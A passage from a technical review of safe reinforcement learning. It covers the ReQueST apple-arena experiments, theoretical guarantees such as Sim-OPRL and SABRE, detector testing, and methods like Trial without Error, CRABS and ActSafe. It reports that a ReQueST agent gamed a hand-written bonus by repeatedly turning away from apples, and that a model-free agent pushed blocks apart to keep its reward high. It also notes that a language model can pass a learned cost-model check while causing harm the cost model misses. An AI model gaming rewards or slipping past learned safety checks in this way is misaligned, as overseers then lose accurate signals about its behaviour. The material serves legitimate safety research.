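The contractors scored clips by reward sketching, which *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced for training robot arms. A person moves the mouse across a panel while the video plays forwards or backwards to match, and draws a curve whose height shows how well things are going at each moment. Cabi and colleagues reported that one person could score hundreds of frames a minute. The apple contractors scored about 42 a minute, only slightly faster than the person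 who later labelled racing clips one step at a time for Kazantzidis and colleagues, but each score carried more information than a choice between three labels.

Rahtz and colleagues gave the contractors a scale:

| What the clip shows | Height of the curve |
|---|---|
| No apple in view, or too blurry to tell | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| An apple closer still | 7.5 |
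| An apple within reach | 10 |
| The edge or a block too close, or a fall | −10 |

The reward model learned these heights divided by ten, and a hazard hidden by blur counted as neutral.

Contractors could not use any height between 0 and −10. They had to switch to −10 as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, even if an apple was within reach, because safety mattered more than eating. As a result, the reward model learned to penalise a strip of safe floor along the edge as well as the drop itself.

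The strip leaves room for error. If it is half a metre wide and the simulator's estimate of the agent's position is off by 30 centimetres, a plan that seems to stay just outside the strip will still avoid a fall. But the instructions did not say how close was too close, so the width of the strip depended on one contractor's judgement. Frames near a hazard were uncommon, so the researchers drew 30% of each training batch from them to keep them from having too little influence on the reward model.

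A first-person camera does not show what is behind the agent, a problem the racing game did not have. The reward model scores one image at a time, so if the agent backed towards the edge, the image would show only safe floor. The experiment did not test this case because the planner considered only turning and walking forward.

### A bonus written by hand

On these scores alone, the best strategy would be to walk up to an apple and stand beside it for the rest of the episode. Rahtz and colleagues therefore made the planner add a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, which normally meant that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it.

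The agent found another way to earn the bonus. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, then turned back and did it again. This is the kind of reward hacking that ReQueST's high-reward clips are supposed to expose before deployment. They could not do so here because the search for those clips used only the reward model's output, not the bonus.

The bonus also undermined the priority that the contractors had expressed. Each step inside the marked strip loses the agent about 1 point. The planner looks 100 steps ahead and discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so an apple at the end of a plan is still worth 37 points. A plan that crosses the strip for ten steps to reach an apple would therefore score better than staying put. Walking from an apple straight into the strip would also trigger the bonus, because the predicted reward would fall from 0.7 to −1.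 Both risks are greatest in the smallest arena, where the apples are closest to the edge.

### Results at the cliff edge

For each arena, Rahtz and colleagues trained three reward models on the same sketches and used each in five runs of 100 episodes. The agent used model predictive control, comparing 128 imagined action sequences and replanning every 50 steps. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines, which is too slow to control a physical robot in real time.

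The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. The model-free agent, which learned by trial and error from the true rewards, ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the arena.

The contractors themselves had all of those falls. Together, the figures imply that they fell about 300 times or more in at least one arena. That would be intolerable at a real cliff, although people there would take more care than contractors paid by the hour to explore a game. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent falls, and suggest rewarding contractors for caution. They also point out that some tasks could use recordings of work people would be doing anyway, which would add no new accidents.

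The model-free agent was a weak baseline for safety because nothing in its design limited accidents during training. It lost 1 point per fall and gained 1 per apple. When the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10, it failed to learn the task. They did not test a method built for safe exploration, though they say a comparison with a learned safety constraint would be invaluable.

With the original three labels, the agent collected barely one apple per episode, because very few clips showed the only event that counted as "good". This is a reason to prefer sketches for teaching the task, but not evidence that three labels are too few to teach a hazard.

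The number of apples eaten stopped rising after about 250 sketches, roughly a third of the total, so labelling more clips would not have helped the agent eat many more. The researchers did not plot safety against the number of sketches, and safety might have needed more. The environment model's prediction error fell as a power law with the amount of training data, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by a similar proportion. They measured this on recordings of random actions, so it does not show how many hours of careful human exploration a given accuracy would require.

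### Results with the blocks

With the blocks, the model-free agent ate hardly any apples. It learned to move the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Once the reward was at its maximum, eating an apple could not raise it, so the agent could no longer learn that apples were valuable.

Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. The agent touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other variant. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the blocks being hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

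This was a fair test of avoiding red obstacles, but it hardly tested whether the agent would tamper when it could gain by doing so. The ReQueST agent's reward came from a network trained on the contractors' sketches, and the distance between the blocks had no effect on that reward, so the agent would have gained nothing by pushing them apart. Kumar and colleagues designed REALab so that every kind of feedback, including a person's ratings, passes through objects that the agent can disturb. A harder test of ReQueST would have sent the sketches through the blocks too.

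### The run without recorded accidents

The agent might have avoided the edge only because its training data showed contractors falling off it, so Rahtz and colleagues also ran the process with every unsafe recording filtered out. They needed new sketches because the old reward model had learned from clips made by a simulator whose training data included falls. The new agents were about as safe as the old ones, both at the cliff edge and with the blocks.

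The filter removed the accidents but kept most of the near misses. Because the instructions had told contractors to visit the edges of the arena, thousands of recordings could still show what the floor looks like just before it ends. If everyone had stayed in the middle, the simulator would have had little data for drawing the edge, and the contractor would have had nothing to mark. The run therefore supports collecting data close to a hazard, but gives no reason to think that data from far away would be enough.

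It also doesn't show that the simulator could predict a fall. The simulator had no falls in its data, so it might have drawn more floor beyond the edge. A plan that crossed the marked strip and continued over this imaginary floor would lose points only for the steps inside the strip. That penalty was probably enough to rule out such plans because there was nothing to gain on the other side, but it might not be enough if an apple appeared to lie beyond the edge.

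The statistical evidence is also weaker than 15 runs per arena suggests. Those runs shared one environment model and one set of sketches, so they show little about how the result would vary with a different contractor or another two weeks of training. Falls could have increased slightly even though the result was "no significant change".

Later work on robot arms gives more reason to doubt that a simulator trained only on successes will predict failures. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such simulators, the real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this tendency on a physical arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They took 30 action sequences that had failed on the arm and checked whether the simulator's predicted outcome looked more like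 a recorded success or a recorded failure. After the simulator was trained further on successful demonstrations alone, 27 of the 30 predictions looked more like successes.

To correct this, Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, then carried out the altered actions to see which ones failed. Adding these recordings to the training data reduced the false successes to 10 or 12 out of 30, depending on the training run. However, in one set of simulated tasks, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. The method also requires real failures, so it is suitable when a robot might drop a cup but too dangerous when it might fall off a cliff.

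*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides contrasting evidence. After fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations, its video model, Prophet, generated realistic failures, such as the arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after touching it. The two findings are compatible because a model can generate a believable failure without predicting the one that would really follow from a given action, and Xu and colleagues checked their predictions against real outcomes. It may also be easier to simulate an arm continuing past its target than to work out whether a loose grip will hold.

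Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled unsafe runs in the data, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. That seems the better default when the accident can be staged harmlessly. The safe-only run is most relevant when it can't, but people can still approach the danger and see it clearly.

### Why the agent missed apples

To investigate a failure, Rahtz and colleagues could load the moment it happened into the learned simulator and steer from there with a keyboard, while a graph showed how the predicted reward changed. They could also look at the plans the agent had rejected. In one case, the agent had an apple in view but walked the other way. One of its imagined plans went to the apple, but the reward model had failed to respond to it.

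Complete failures like this were rare. More often, the predicted reward fluctuated as the simulator's apples flickered in and out of view, or failed to rise steadily as the agent approached. Sometimes it was slightly too low to trigger the bonus. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that the simulator's poor images caused most of these errors, but they could not rule out inconsistent sketching.

There was already reason to doubt the sketches, because Cabi and colleagues had found that people agreed well on which moments in a video were better than others, but not on the overall scale of the scores. They therefore trained their reward model to rank the moments within a video and to tell successful moments from unsuccessful ones, rather than to match the sketched values. The apple experiment used the raw heights as training targets and then added a bonus that depended on the exact values 0.7 and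 0.1. Sharper images would make distances easier to judge, but two people could still draw the same approach at different heights. This disagreement matters less for the hazard, because the contractors had only one score to give it.

The analysis says much more about missed apples than about falls, so it is of limited help in predicting what would cause an accident.

### Settings chosen in the real arena

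Researchers usually choose a reward model's settings, such as its learning rate, by holding back some of the labelled data and picking the settings that give the smallest error on it. Rahtz and colleagues found that this error poorly predicted how well the agent would do. The labelled clips came from random actions or from a search for extreme scores, so they did not represent the situations that the finished agent would meet. The bonus also made the agent sensitive to small errors that barely affected the average error.

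In the end, they chose the settings that produced the best agents in the arena. They acknowledge that this would be impossible in a real application, where running a badly tuned agent is the risk the method is meant to avoid. The count of training accidents includes only the contractors' mistakes, so it leaves out any falls during these trials. It also leaves out any falls while the model-free agent's settings were being chosen in the same arenas, so the omission does not clearly favour either side. But the reported safety results are for an agent that had already been through a round of live testing.

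The trials could have taken place inside the learned simulator if it had stayed coherent for a whole episode and closely matched the arena, but it did neither. Newer simulators can stay coherent for that long, though the robot-arm results show that a clear video can still show the wrong outcome.

Rahtz and colleagues thought a carefully made test set would have been the most principled solution. They started making one by steering through the simulator and sketching the rewards themselves, but gave up because they would have had to repeat the work for all six arenas. A team with a single real task would need only one test set. It would have to include approaches to the hazard, unlike the clips in Rahtz and colleagues' trial version, which showed an agent walking straight up to an apple.

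## What can be guaranteed

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains but did not prove any theorem about it. Any such theorem has to assume something about the environment, because recordings and labels together may not be enough to determine whether an action is deadly.

### Two environments with the same data

Suppose the toy car's recordings contain every possible move on squares 1 to 5 except "forward" from square 5. Two environments fit these recordings equally well. In the first, a bridge leads from square 5 to a second parking bay, worth +2. In the second, there is no bridge, so driving forward from square 5 sends the car over the cliff, which is worth −10. The bay on square 1 is worth +1 in both.

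A program now shows the user pictures of the second bay and of a fallen car. The user labels the bay good and the fall unsafe, and would do so in either environment. The program can learn from these labels which of the pictured states is bad, but not which one lies ahead of square 5, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

A learning method receives the same input in both environments, so it has to behave the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if it chooses at random. If it ever drives forward from square 5, it risks a fall in the second environment. If it never does, it earns 1 instead of 2 in the first. Therefore, no method can guarantee both safety and the best return.

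Here the car can stay safe by reversing, because the recordings show that reversing is safe. Now suppose the car has to leave a square from which no move has been recorded. One direction leads to a bay and the other over the edge, but the recordings don't show which. If the car goes forward with probability p, it falls with probability p if the edge is ahead and 1 − p if the two directions are swapped. One of these probabilities is at least a half, whatever the value of p. A safety guarantee therefore needs either data about the relevant actions or an action the designer already knows is safe.

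The argument assumes that the user judges only what the picture shows. A user who knows there is no bridge could mark square 5 itself as unsafe, much as Rahtz and colleagues' contractors marked the floor near the edge. The labels would then contain information about the dynamics that is missing from the recordings. But a user who is unsure whether there is a bridge cannot provide that information.

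### Preferences on simulated trajectories

The closest thing to a theorem for ReQueST comes from Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the environment while it learns. The user compares pairs of imagined trajectories, and the theory assumes that the larger the difference in return, the more likely the user is to prefer the better one. The method has five steps:

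1. Fit a transition model to the recordings, and keep every alternative model that explains them almost as well.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the user's answers so far almost as well as the best one.
3. For each of these reward functions, find the policy that would be best if the transitions were as unfavourable as the recordings allow.
4. From these policies, pick the two whose trajectories give the most disagreement between the remaining reward functions. Simulate a trajectory from each and ask the user which is better.
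5. Return to step 2 until the budget of questions runs out. Then deploy the policy with the highest worst-case return over all the remaining models.

ReQueST's planner uses average predictions where Sim-OPRL uses the worst case, so the theorem for Sim-OPRL does not cover it. With probability at least 1 − δ, Pace and colleagues prove that

shortfall ≤ H × R_max × C × √(c₁L₁ / N_o) + 2κ × √(c₂L₂ / N_p)

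The shortfall is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the learned one. The first term is the transition error, where H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max is the highest possible return, N_o is the number of recorded transitions and C measures how well the recordings cover the best policy. The second term is the reward error, where N_p is the number of comparisons the user has made and κ depends on how the user's answers respond to differences in return. L₁ and L₂ are logarithms that grow with the complexity of the models and the confidence required, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

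If we ignore the logarithms, four times as many comparisons halve the reward error, and four times as many recordings halve the transition error. The transition error does not depend on the number of labels, N_p, so collecting more labels cannot reduce it.

C measures how poorly the recordings cover the best policy's steps. It compares how wrong a plausible transition model can be on those steps with how wrong it is on the recorded ones. C is at most the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often the recordings contain that action in that state. If the best policy spends 10% of its steps on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, C could be as high as 100. Because N_o is under a square root, making up for this could take 10,000 times as many recordings. In the environment with the bridge, C is infinite because the models with and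 without a bridge predict the same result for every recorded move but different results for the last move of the best route. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit there.

The real shortfall can be smaller than the transition error, because errors in the transition and reward models can cancel. Pace and colleagues construct a case with two actions worth 0.8 and 0.4. An agent that knows the true reward but is pessimistic about transitions chooses the worse action. If its reward model is also vague, it rates both actions at 0 and may choose the better one by luck.

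Nobody could use the formula to work out how many questions to ask. With the usual logistic curve for the user's answers, κ is about 5 if returns never exceed 1, but about 22,000 if they can reach 10, and the number of comparisons grows with κ². κ grows this fast because a user faced with a huge difference in returns almost always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the difference. In their experiments, the researchers set the degree of pessimism by hand because the values needed for the theory cannot be estimated.

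The theorem is more useful for showing how the two errors interact. To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε when the transition error is ε_T, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With a target of 20 points, better recordings that reduced the transition error from 15 points to 10 would cut the number of comparisons to a quarter. If the transition error is 20 points or more, no number of comparisons is enough for the guarantee.

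In the experiments, a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. The table gives the average number of comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column of results is for a method that picks the recorded trajectories it is most uncertain about, and the last is for one that can act in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Imagined trajectories (Sim-OPRL) | Live trajectories |
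|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the toy problem, every recorded trajectory passed through a hazard, a state with a negative reward, so comparing those trajectories revealed little about that state. Sim-OPRL could ask the user to compare an imagined trajectory through the hazard with one around it. Performance on this problem fell when the researchers removed the pessimism about transitions. The live method needed the fewest comparisons on most tasks because it could also improve its transition model by acting in the environment, which an agent that stays out of the environment cannot do.

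All of this concerns average return, and a policy with an excellent average can still have accidents. Suppose the bridge exists but is icy, and the car reaches the second bay 95% of the time and falls otherwise. Crossing has an expected return of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4, compared with 1 for reversing. A policy with no shortfall would therefore send the car over the cliff in one run out of twenty. A designer could prevent this with a larger penalty, but the theorem would not directly limit the number of falls.

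### Rules that fit every label so far

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, do limit the number of unsafe actions, to zero. Their user judges whether an action is safe in a given state, so the question on square 5 would be "Is it safe to drive forward here?" A user who knows there is no bridge would answer no. This avoids the problem of the two environments by relying on the user to know where the action leads.

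The method, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules. For example, if the toy strip is extended to 100 squares, with the cliff at an unknown point, each rule has a threshold θ between 1 and 100. Under that rule, driving forward is safe from any square below θ and unsafe from square θ onwards.

Suppose the user has labelled "forward" safe on square 20 and unsafe on square 60. The rules that fit both labels are those with θ from 21 to 60, and they form the version space. Under all of these rules, "forward" is safe up to square 20 and unsafe from square 60. The rules differ on squares 21 to 59, which form the region of disagreement. The car may therefore drive as far as square 21 but no further.

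SABRE then repeats a cycle:

1. Find the policies that are safe under every rule in the version space.
2. Train one of these policies to reach the region of disagreement as often as possible, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Run that policy for several episodes. Afterwards, have the user label the uncertain actions in the states it reached.
4. Discard every rule that contradicts a label.

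At the end, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest task reward among those that all the remaining rules class as safe.

On the strip, the car drives to square 21 and stops. The user labels "forward" safe there, the car moves on to square 22, and so on. If the true threshold is 37, the user gives 17 labels, for squares 21 to 37. The last label is "unsafe", and the car never tries that move.

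With synthesised queries, six labels would always be enough. The program could show square 40 first, then a square halfway along whichever part was still uncertain. Each answer would rule out about half of the remaining thresholds, starting from 40. But the program would need a model that could correctly depict squares nobody had visited. SABRE allows questions only about states that the agent has already observed, because Bennett and colleagues assume that nobody knows in advance what every possible observation looks like. Its user therefore always judges a real scene, but the agent has to travel there first. The agent also has to wait until the end of an episode for its labels. Other researchers have proved separate guarantees for agents that can ask for help while acting.

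SABRE's safety guarantee holds with certainty, both in training and for the final policy. The true rule never contradicts a correct label, so it always stays in the version space, and the agent uses only policies that every rule in the version space allows. The final policy is also close to the best safe one with high probability, if further technical conditions hold.

The certainty depends on two assumptions. The designer must know at least one policy that is always safe, such as standing still for a cleaning robot or handing control to an expert, and the true rule must be among the candidates. If the strip had a pothole on square 12, no threshold rule could describe it. The "safe" label on square 20 would make every remaining rule classify square 12 as safe, and the car would drive into the pothole without asking. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation.

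A broader set of candidates makes that mistake less likely but restricts the car more. If the set included every neural network that fits the labels, some would probably classify almost any unfamiliar image as unsafe, and the car might be limited to its known safe policy. ReQueST's ensemble is a small sample of these networks. Even when its four members all classify a state as safe, another network that fits the labels equally well might classify it as unsafe.

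In the one experiment, the agent had four actions and episodes of five steps, and it received numerical safety features for each action. The candidate rules were weighted sums of these features, so a standard optimisation program could check whether any of them classified an action differently. Over 7,000 episodes, repeated five times, the agent took no unsafe actions and ended with about the same return as an ordinary algorithm that ignored safety. It needed labels for only about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it met. Because it was cautious, it spent most of the run on a path with low rewards, where it could learn the safety rule faster.

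### What a test on unsafe states can show

Where no theorem applies, a designer can still test the finished detector. If it makes no errors in 300 random checks, the designer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. The same limit applies to the share of unsafe states it misses, if all 300 checks are on unsafe states. A detector that misses a share p of the unsafe states in deployment has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching n independent ones in a row. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a detector that misses 1% or more of unsafe states would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

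If a test on n states has no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is roughly 10% for 30 states and 0.1% for 3,000. A single miss among 300 states raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation works for any detector, including a neural network that nobody understands, but the 300 states must be independent and come from deployment. Fifty frames of the same fall count as roughly one state. Collecting unsafe states in deployment also conflicts with the detector's purpose, which is to keep the agent out of them. If an agent meets an unsafe state once in every thousand runs, collecting 300 takes about 300,000 runs and 300 accidents. Few designers could do that outside a simulator, and a result obtained in a simulator holds only for that simulator.

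ReQueST's queries can't replace such a sample, because a search selects them. If a fifth of the unsafe states in deployment were potholes that the detector always missed, a search for the lowest predicted reward could still turn up 300 cliffs, all of which the detector recognised. Queries chosen for disagreement may instead make the detector look worse than it is, since they come from the cases that are hardest for it.

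*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* uses a related argument to set a detector's threshold. The detector raises an alarm whenever the robot's state is within a threshold distance of a state where a person stopped an earlier run as unsafe. If a new state of this kind comes from the same source as the N recorded ones, it is equally likely to have any rank when all N + 1 are ordered by their distance from the others. The detector therefore catches it with probability at least k/(N + 1) if the threshold is set at the k-th smallest distance.

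With 25 recorded errors, this method can guarantee a detection rate of at most 25/26, or about 96%. A guarantee of 99% needs at least 99 errors. The guarantee holds for any distance measure, but a poor one produces more false alarms. It applies only to the policy the person watched, under the same starting conditions. If the robot then changes its behaviour to avoid the flagged region, its remaining errors may differ in kind, and the old recordings no longer guarantee a detection rate for them.

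### Recent methods that learn from fixed data

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 learn about safety from people's judgements or demonstrations with little or no live exploration, but most offer no guarantee about the finished agent. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) train a policy directly on feedback about which of two recorded clips did the task better and whether each clip was safe. They tested it with both real human feedback and simulated labels, but give no statistical guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers a safety limit from people's comparisons, but still fine-tunes the agent in the live environment and assumes the comparisons contain no mistakes.

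The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs neither labels nor recordings of unsafe behaviour. It starts from demonstrations by an expert who knows the hazard and avoids it efficiently. It then uses a learned dynamics model to generate nearby routes that would have earned more reward. The expert would probably have taken these routes if they were safe, so the method treats them as examples of the hazard.

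The method requires knowing the expert's goal, and errors in the dynamics model affect what the agent learns. The agent learns to avoid a harmless place if the model includes a shortcut that doesn't exist, and learns nothing about a hazard if the model omits a real shortcut through it. Zhang and colleagues analyse how far such errors can shift the result when the constraint has a known formula, such as a circle of unknown size, but they give no comparable analysis for their neural network version.

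Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final safety test for language models. They train a cost model on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful, then train a language model to be helpful while keeping the predicted cost low. They then estimate its average cost on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on that average exceeds a set limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The designer chooses the maximum probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

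But this "cost" is the output of the learned cost model, so a language model can pass the test while causing a kind of harm that the cost model fails to recognise. The guarantee covers the error from testing on a limited number of prompts, but not errors in the cost model. It also limits only the average cost, so a language model that passes could still produce rare, very harmful responses.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the training data. A labeller compares short clips for safety, and a network trained on these comparisons scores every recorded run. The labeller also marks each of 200 randomly chosen runs as within or over a set budget of unsafe behaviour. These 200 labels determine how many of the high-scoring runs the agent may learn to imitate.

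The first test covers the top 15% of runs, which would include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. If more than a quarter of the top runs were unsafe, there would be less than a 10% chance of finding four or fewer unsafe ones among those 30. Finding four or fewer is therefore enough to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most a quarter of the selected runs are unsafe. If the count is higher, the procedure issues no certificate and instead makes a cautious selection, marked as uncertified. Random sampling makes the calculation valid even if the scoring network is bad, although certificates then become rare.

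The procedure issued certificates for four of 15 simulated tasks, and its policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15. Haroon and Fleming stress that the certificate covers the data, not the policy. In a task with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A policy that imitated only safe runs also went over budget, with a cost of 37. Small errors in imitation can take an agent into situations that none of its examples covered.

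The labels came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiments did not include human labelling errors. Haroon and Fleming had to run the finished policies to find out how often they went over budget. Using the same kind of confidence limit as for 300 unsafe states, they put the chance of going over budget at about 22% per run across the 15 tasks, compared with 63% for policies that imitated all the recordings.

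## How this differs from learning safety by live exploration

Live methods run the agent from the start of training rather than after it. The agent learns from what its actions do, and the designer tries to keep the harm small while it learns.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard formulation is constrained reinforcement learning, which counts harm separately from reward and calls it cost. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give the example of a robot that earns more reward the closer it is to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The agent looks for the policy π that achieves

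the highest J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is a limit set by the designer. This limit rules out any policy whose expected cost is above d, however high its reward, whereas in ReQueST's planner a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

The policy can still incur as much expected cost as the constraint allows. In the earlier example, 5% of crossings of the icy bridge to the bay worth 2 end in a fall. If a fall now gives no reward and a cost of 1, crossing has an expected reward of 1.9, compared with 1 for reversing, and an expected cost of 0.05. If d is 0.02, the best policy crosses in 40% of runs and reverses in the rest, which makes its expected cost exactly 0.02 (0.4 × 0.05). This policy meets the constraint, but one run in fifty ends in a fall. That rate may be acceptable for minor damage such as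 scratched bumpers, but not for falls from a cliff.

Setting d to 0 would rule out the bridge, because costs are never negative and any chance of a fall would make the average cost positive. But the car would have to know about the ice before its first crossing. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, point out that in many constrained methods the agent observes a cost only after incurring it, so it has to produce unsafe trajectories to learn which ones are unsafe. These methods greatly reduce the number of violations, but they needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even for a simple pendulum.

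### A person who blocks the action

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person sees each of the agent's actions before it takes effect and replaces any that would be catastrophic. The agent receives a penalty for the attempt. On the strip, the person would change "forward" on square 5 to "back", so the car would lose points but not fall.

Two of the researchers did this for slowed-down Atari games, watching every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions and let it supervise the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold to favour blocking a harmless action over allowing a dangerous one.

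In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting the player's own barriers. The agents learned both games without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 50 per 10,000 frames without supervision to 1 with it.

A large penalty without blocking worked less well, and agents trained this way kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids the danger zone, it stops getting new data showing that the zone is dangerous. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.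 It stopped attempting catastrophic actions when the researchers turned off its learning and made it always choose its most probable action. This is a good reason to keep the hazard detector separate from an agent that is still learning, as both the Blocker and ReQueST do.

The main obstacle is the amount of human time:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

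For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that attempted catastrophes this rarely, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

Synthesised queries reduce the middle factor. If half of the imagined situations showed a hazard, 120 hazardous examples would take only 240 labels, or about three minutes at the same speed. Much of the work then shifts to collecting data for the environment model, as it did in the apple arena.

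Blocking also requires the person to react in time. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, and ruled out tasks that are inherently too fast for a person. A user labelling an imagined clip can take as long as necessary. Two years before ReQueST, Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn a world model in safe regions and use it to recognise catastrophic actions it had never tried. They compared this to chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

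### Growing a region known to be safe

Luo and Ma's method, CRABS, starts with a formula that defines the unsafe states, such as a pole tilting more than 1.5 radians from vertical, which is almost horizontal. It also needs a starting policy that is safe, though it may be useless for the task. From these, it learns a function h, called a barrier certificate, with three properties:

1. h is at least 0 in the starting state.
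2. h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If h is at least 0 in the current state, it is also at least 0 in every next state that the learned dynamics model considers plausible under the current policy.

An agent that starts in the region where h ≥ 0 therefore stays there, and the region contains no unsafe states. Like UNISafe's safety value, the third property also excludes states that are still safe but inevitably lead to an accident.

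To explore, the agent considers small random variations on its certified policy. It carries one out only if every plausible result stays inside the region, and otherwise follows the certified policy. The new data makes the model's predictions more precise, so more states satisfy the third property and the region grows.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated pole-balancing tasks, three of which rewarded the agent for going close to the safety limit. CRABS never broke the limit in training, while earlier methods broke it hundreds of times before earning decent rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm earned more than CRABS on two of the tasks, but broke the limit many times.

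The zero violations during training are an experimental result. To prove that none would occur, CRABS would need a dynamics model whose range of predictions always contains the true outcome. It approximates that range with an ensemble, whose members can make the same mistake. The states in the experiments consisted of only two to four numbers, and Luo and Ma found it harder to learn a sufficiently accurate model when states had more.

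In CRABS, the designer defines the unsafe states and the agent learns which safe states lead to them, whereas in ReQueST the program learns from the user's labels which states are unsafe. Nobody can write a formula over camera pixels for "about to knock over a vase", so CRABS would need something like ReQueST's reward model before it could learn to avoid that state.

### Exploring within the worst forecast

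ActSafe applies a similar idea to camera images. It predicts the expected cost of a policy with several plausible dynamics models and judges the policy by the highest prediction. If three models predict costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, and the limit is 1, ActSafe rejects the policy because of the 1.4, even though the average is 0.7.

ActSafe first runs the policy, among those that pass, whose outcomes its models are most uncertain about, because that run should improve the models most. As the models improve, more policies pass. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising the task reward. ReQueST also looks for disagreement between networks, but uses it to choose a clip rather than a real journey.

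A theorem by As and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the method runs during learning has an expected cost within the limit. It assumes that the designer knows the cost function and at least one safe policy, and that the dynamics are smooth enough for the model to estimate its own uncertainty correctly. The theorem limits only the average cost, so it would still allow occasional trips over the icy bridge.

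With a pendulum and a simple statistical model, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while learning, whereas a version that used average predictions did. Camera images required a neural network, which cannot predict danger before it has any data, so the researchers first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than the methods they compared it with. They describe the first phase as a stand-in for collecting data under supervision, but it raises the same problem as ReQueST's random driving data.

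### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A person does not need to watch every step if the agent can tell when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of the chances at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

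The method assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

extra risk ≤ L × distance between the two situations

The agent chooses an action using candidate policies weighted by how well they have matched the mentor so far. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor.

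This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent has to guess in sections where it has never asked, and the small risks accumulate. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

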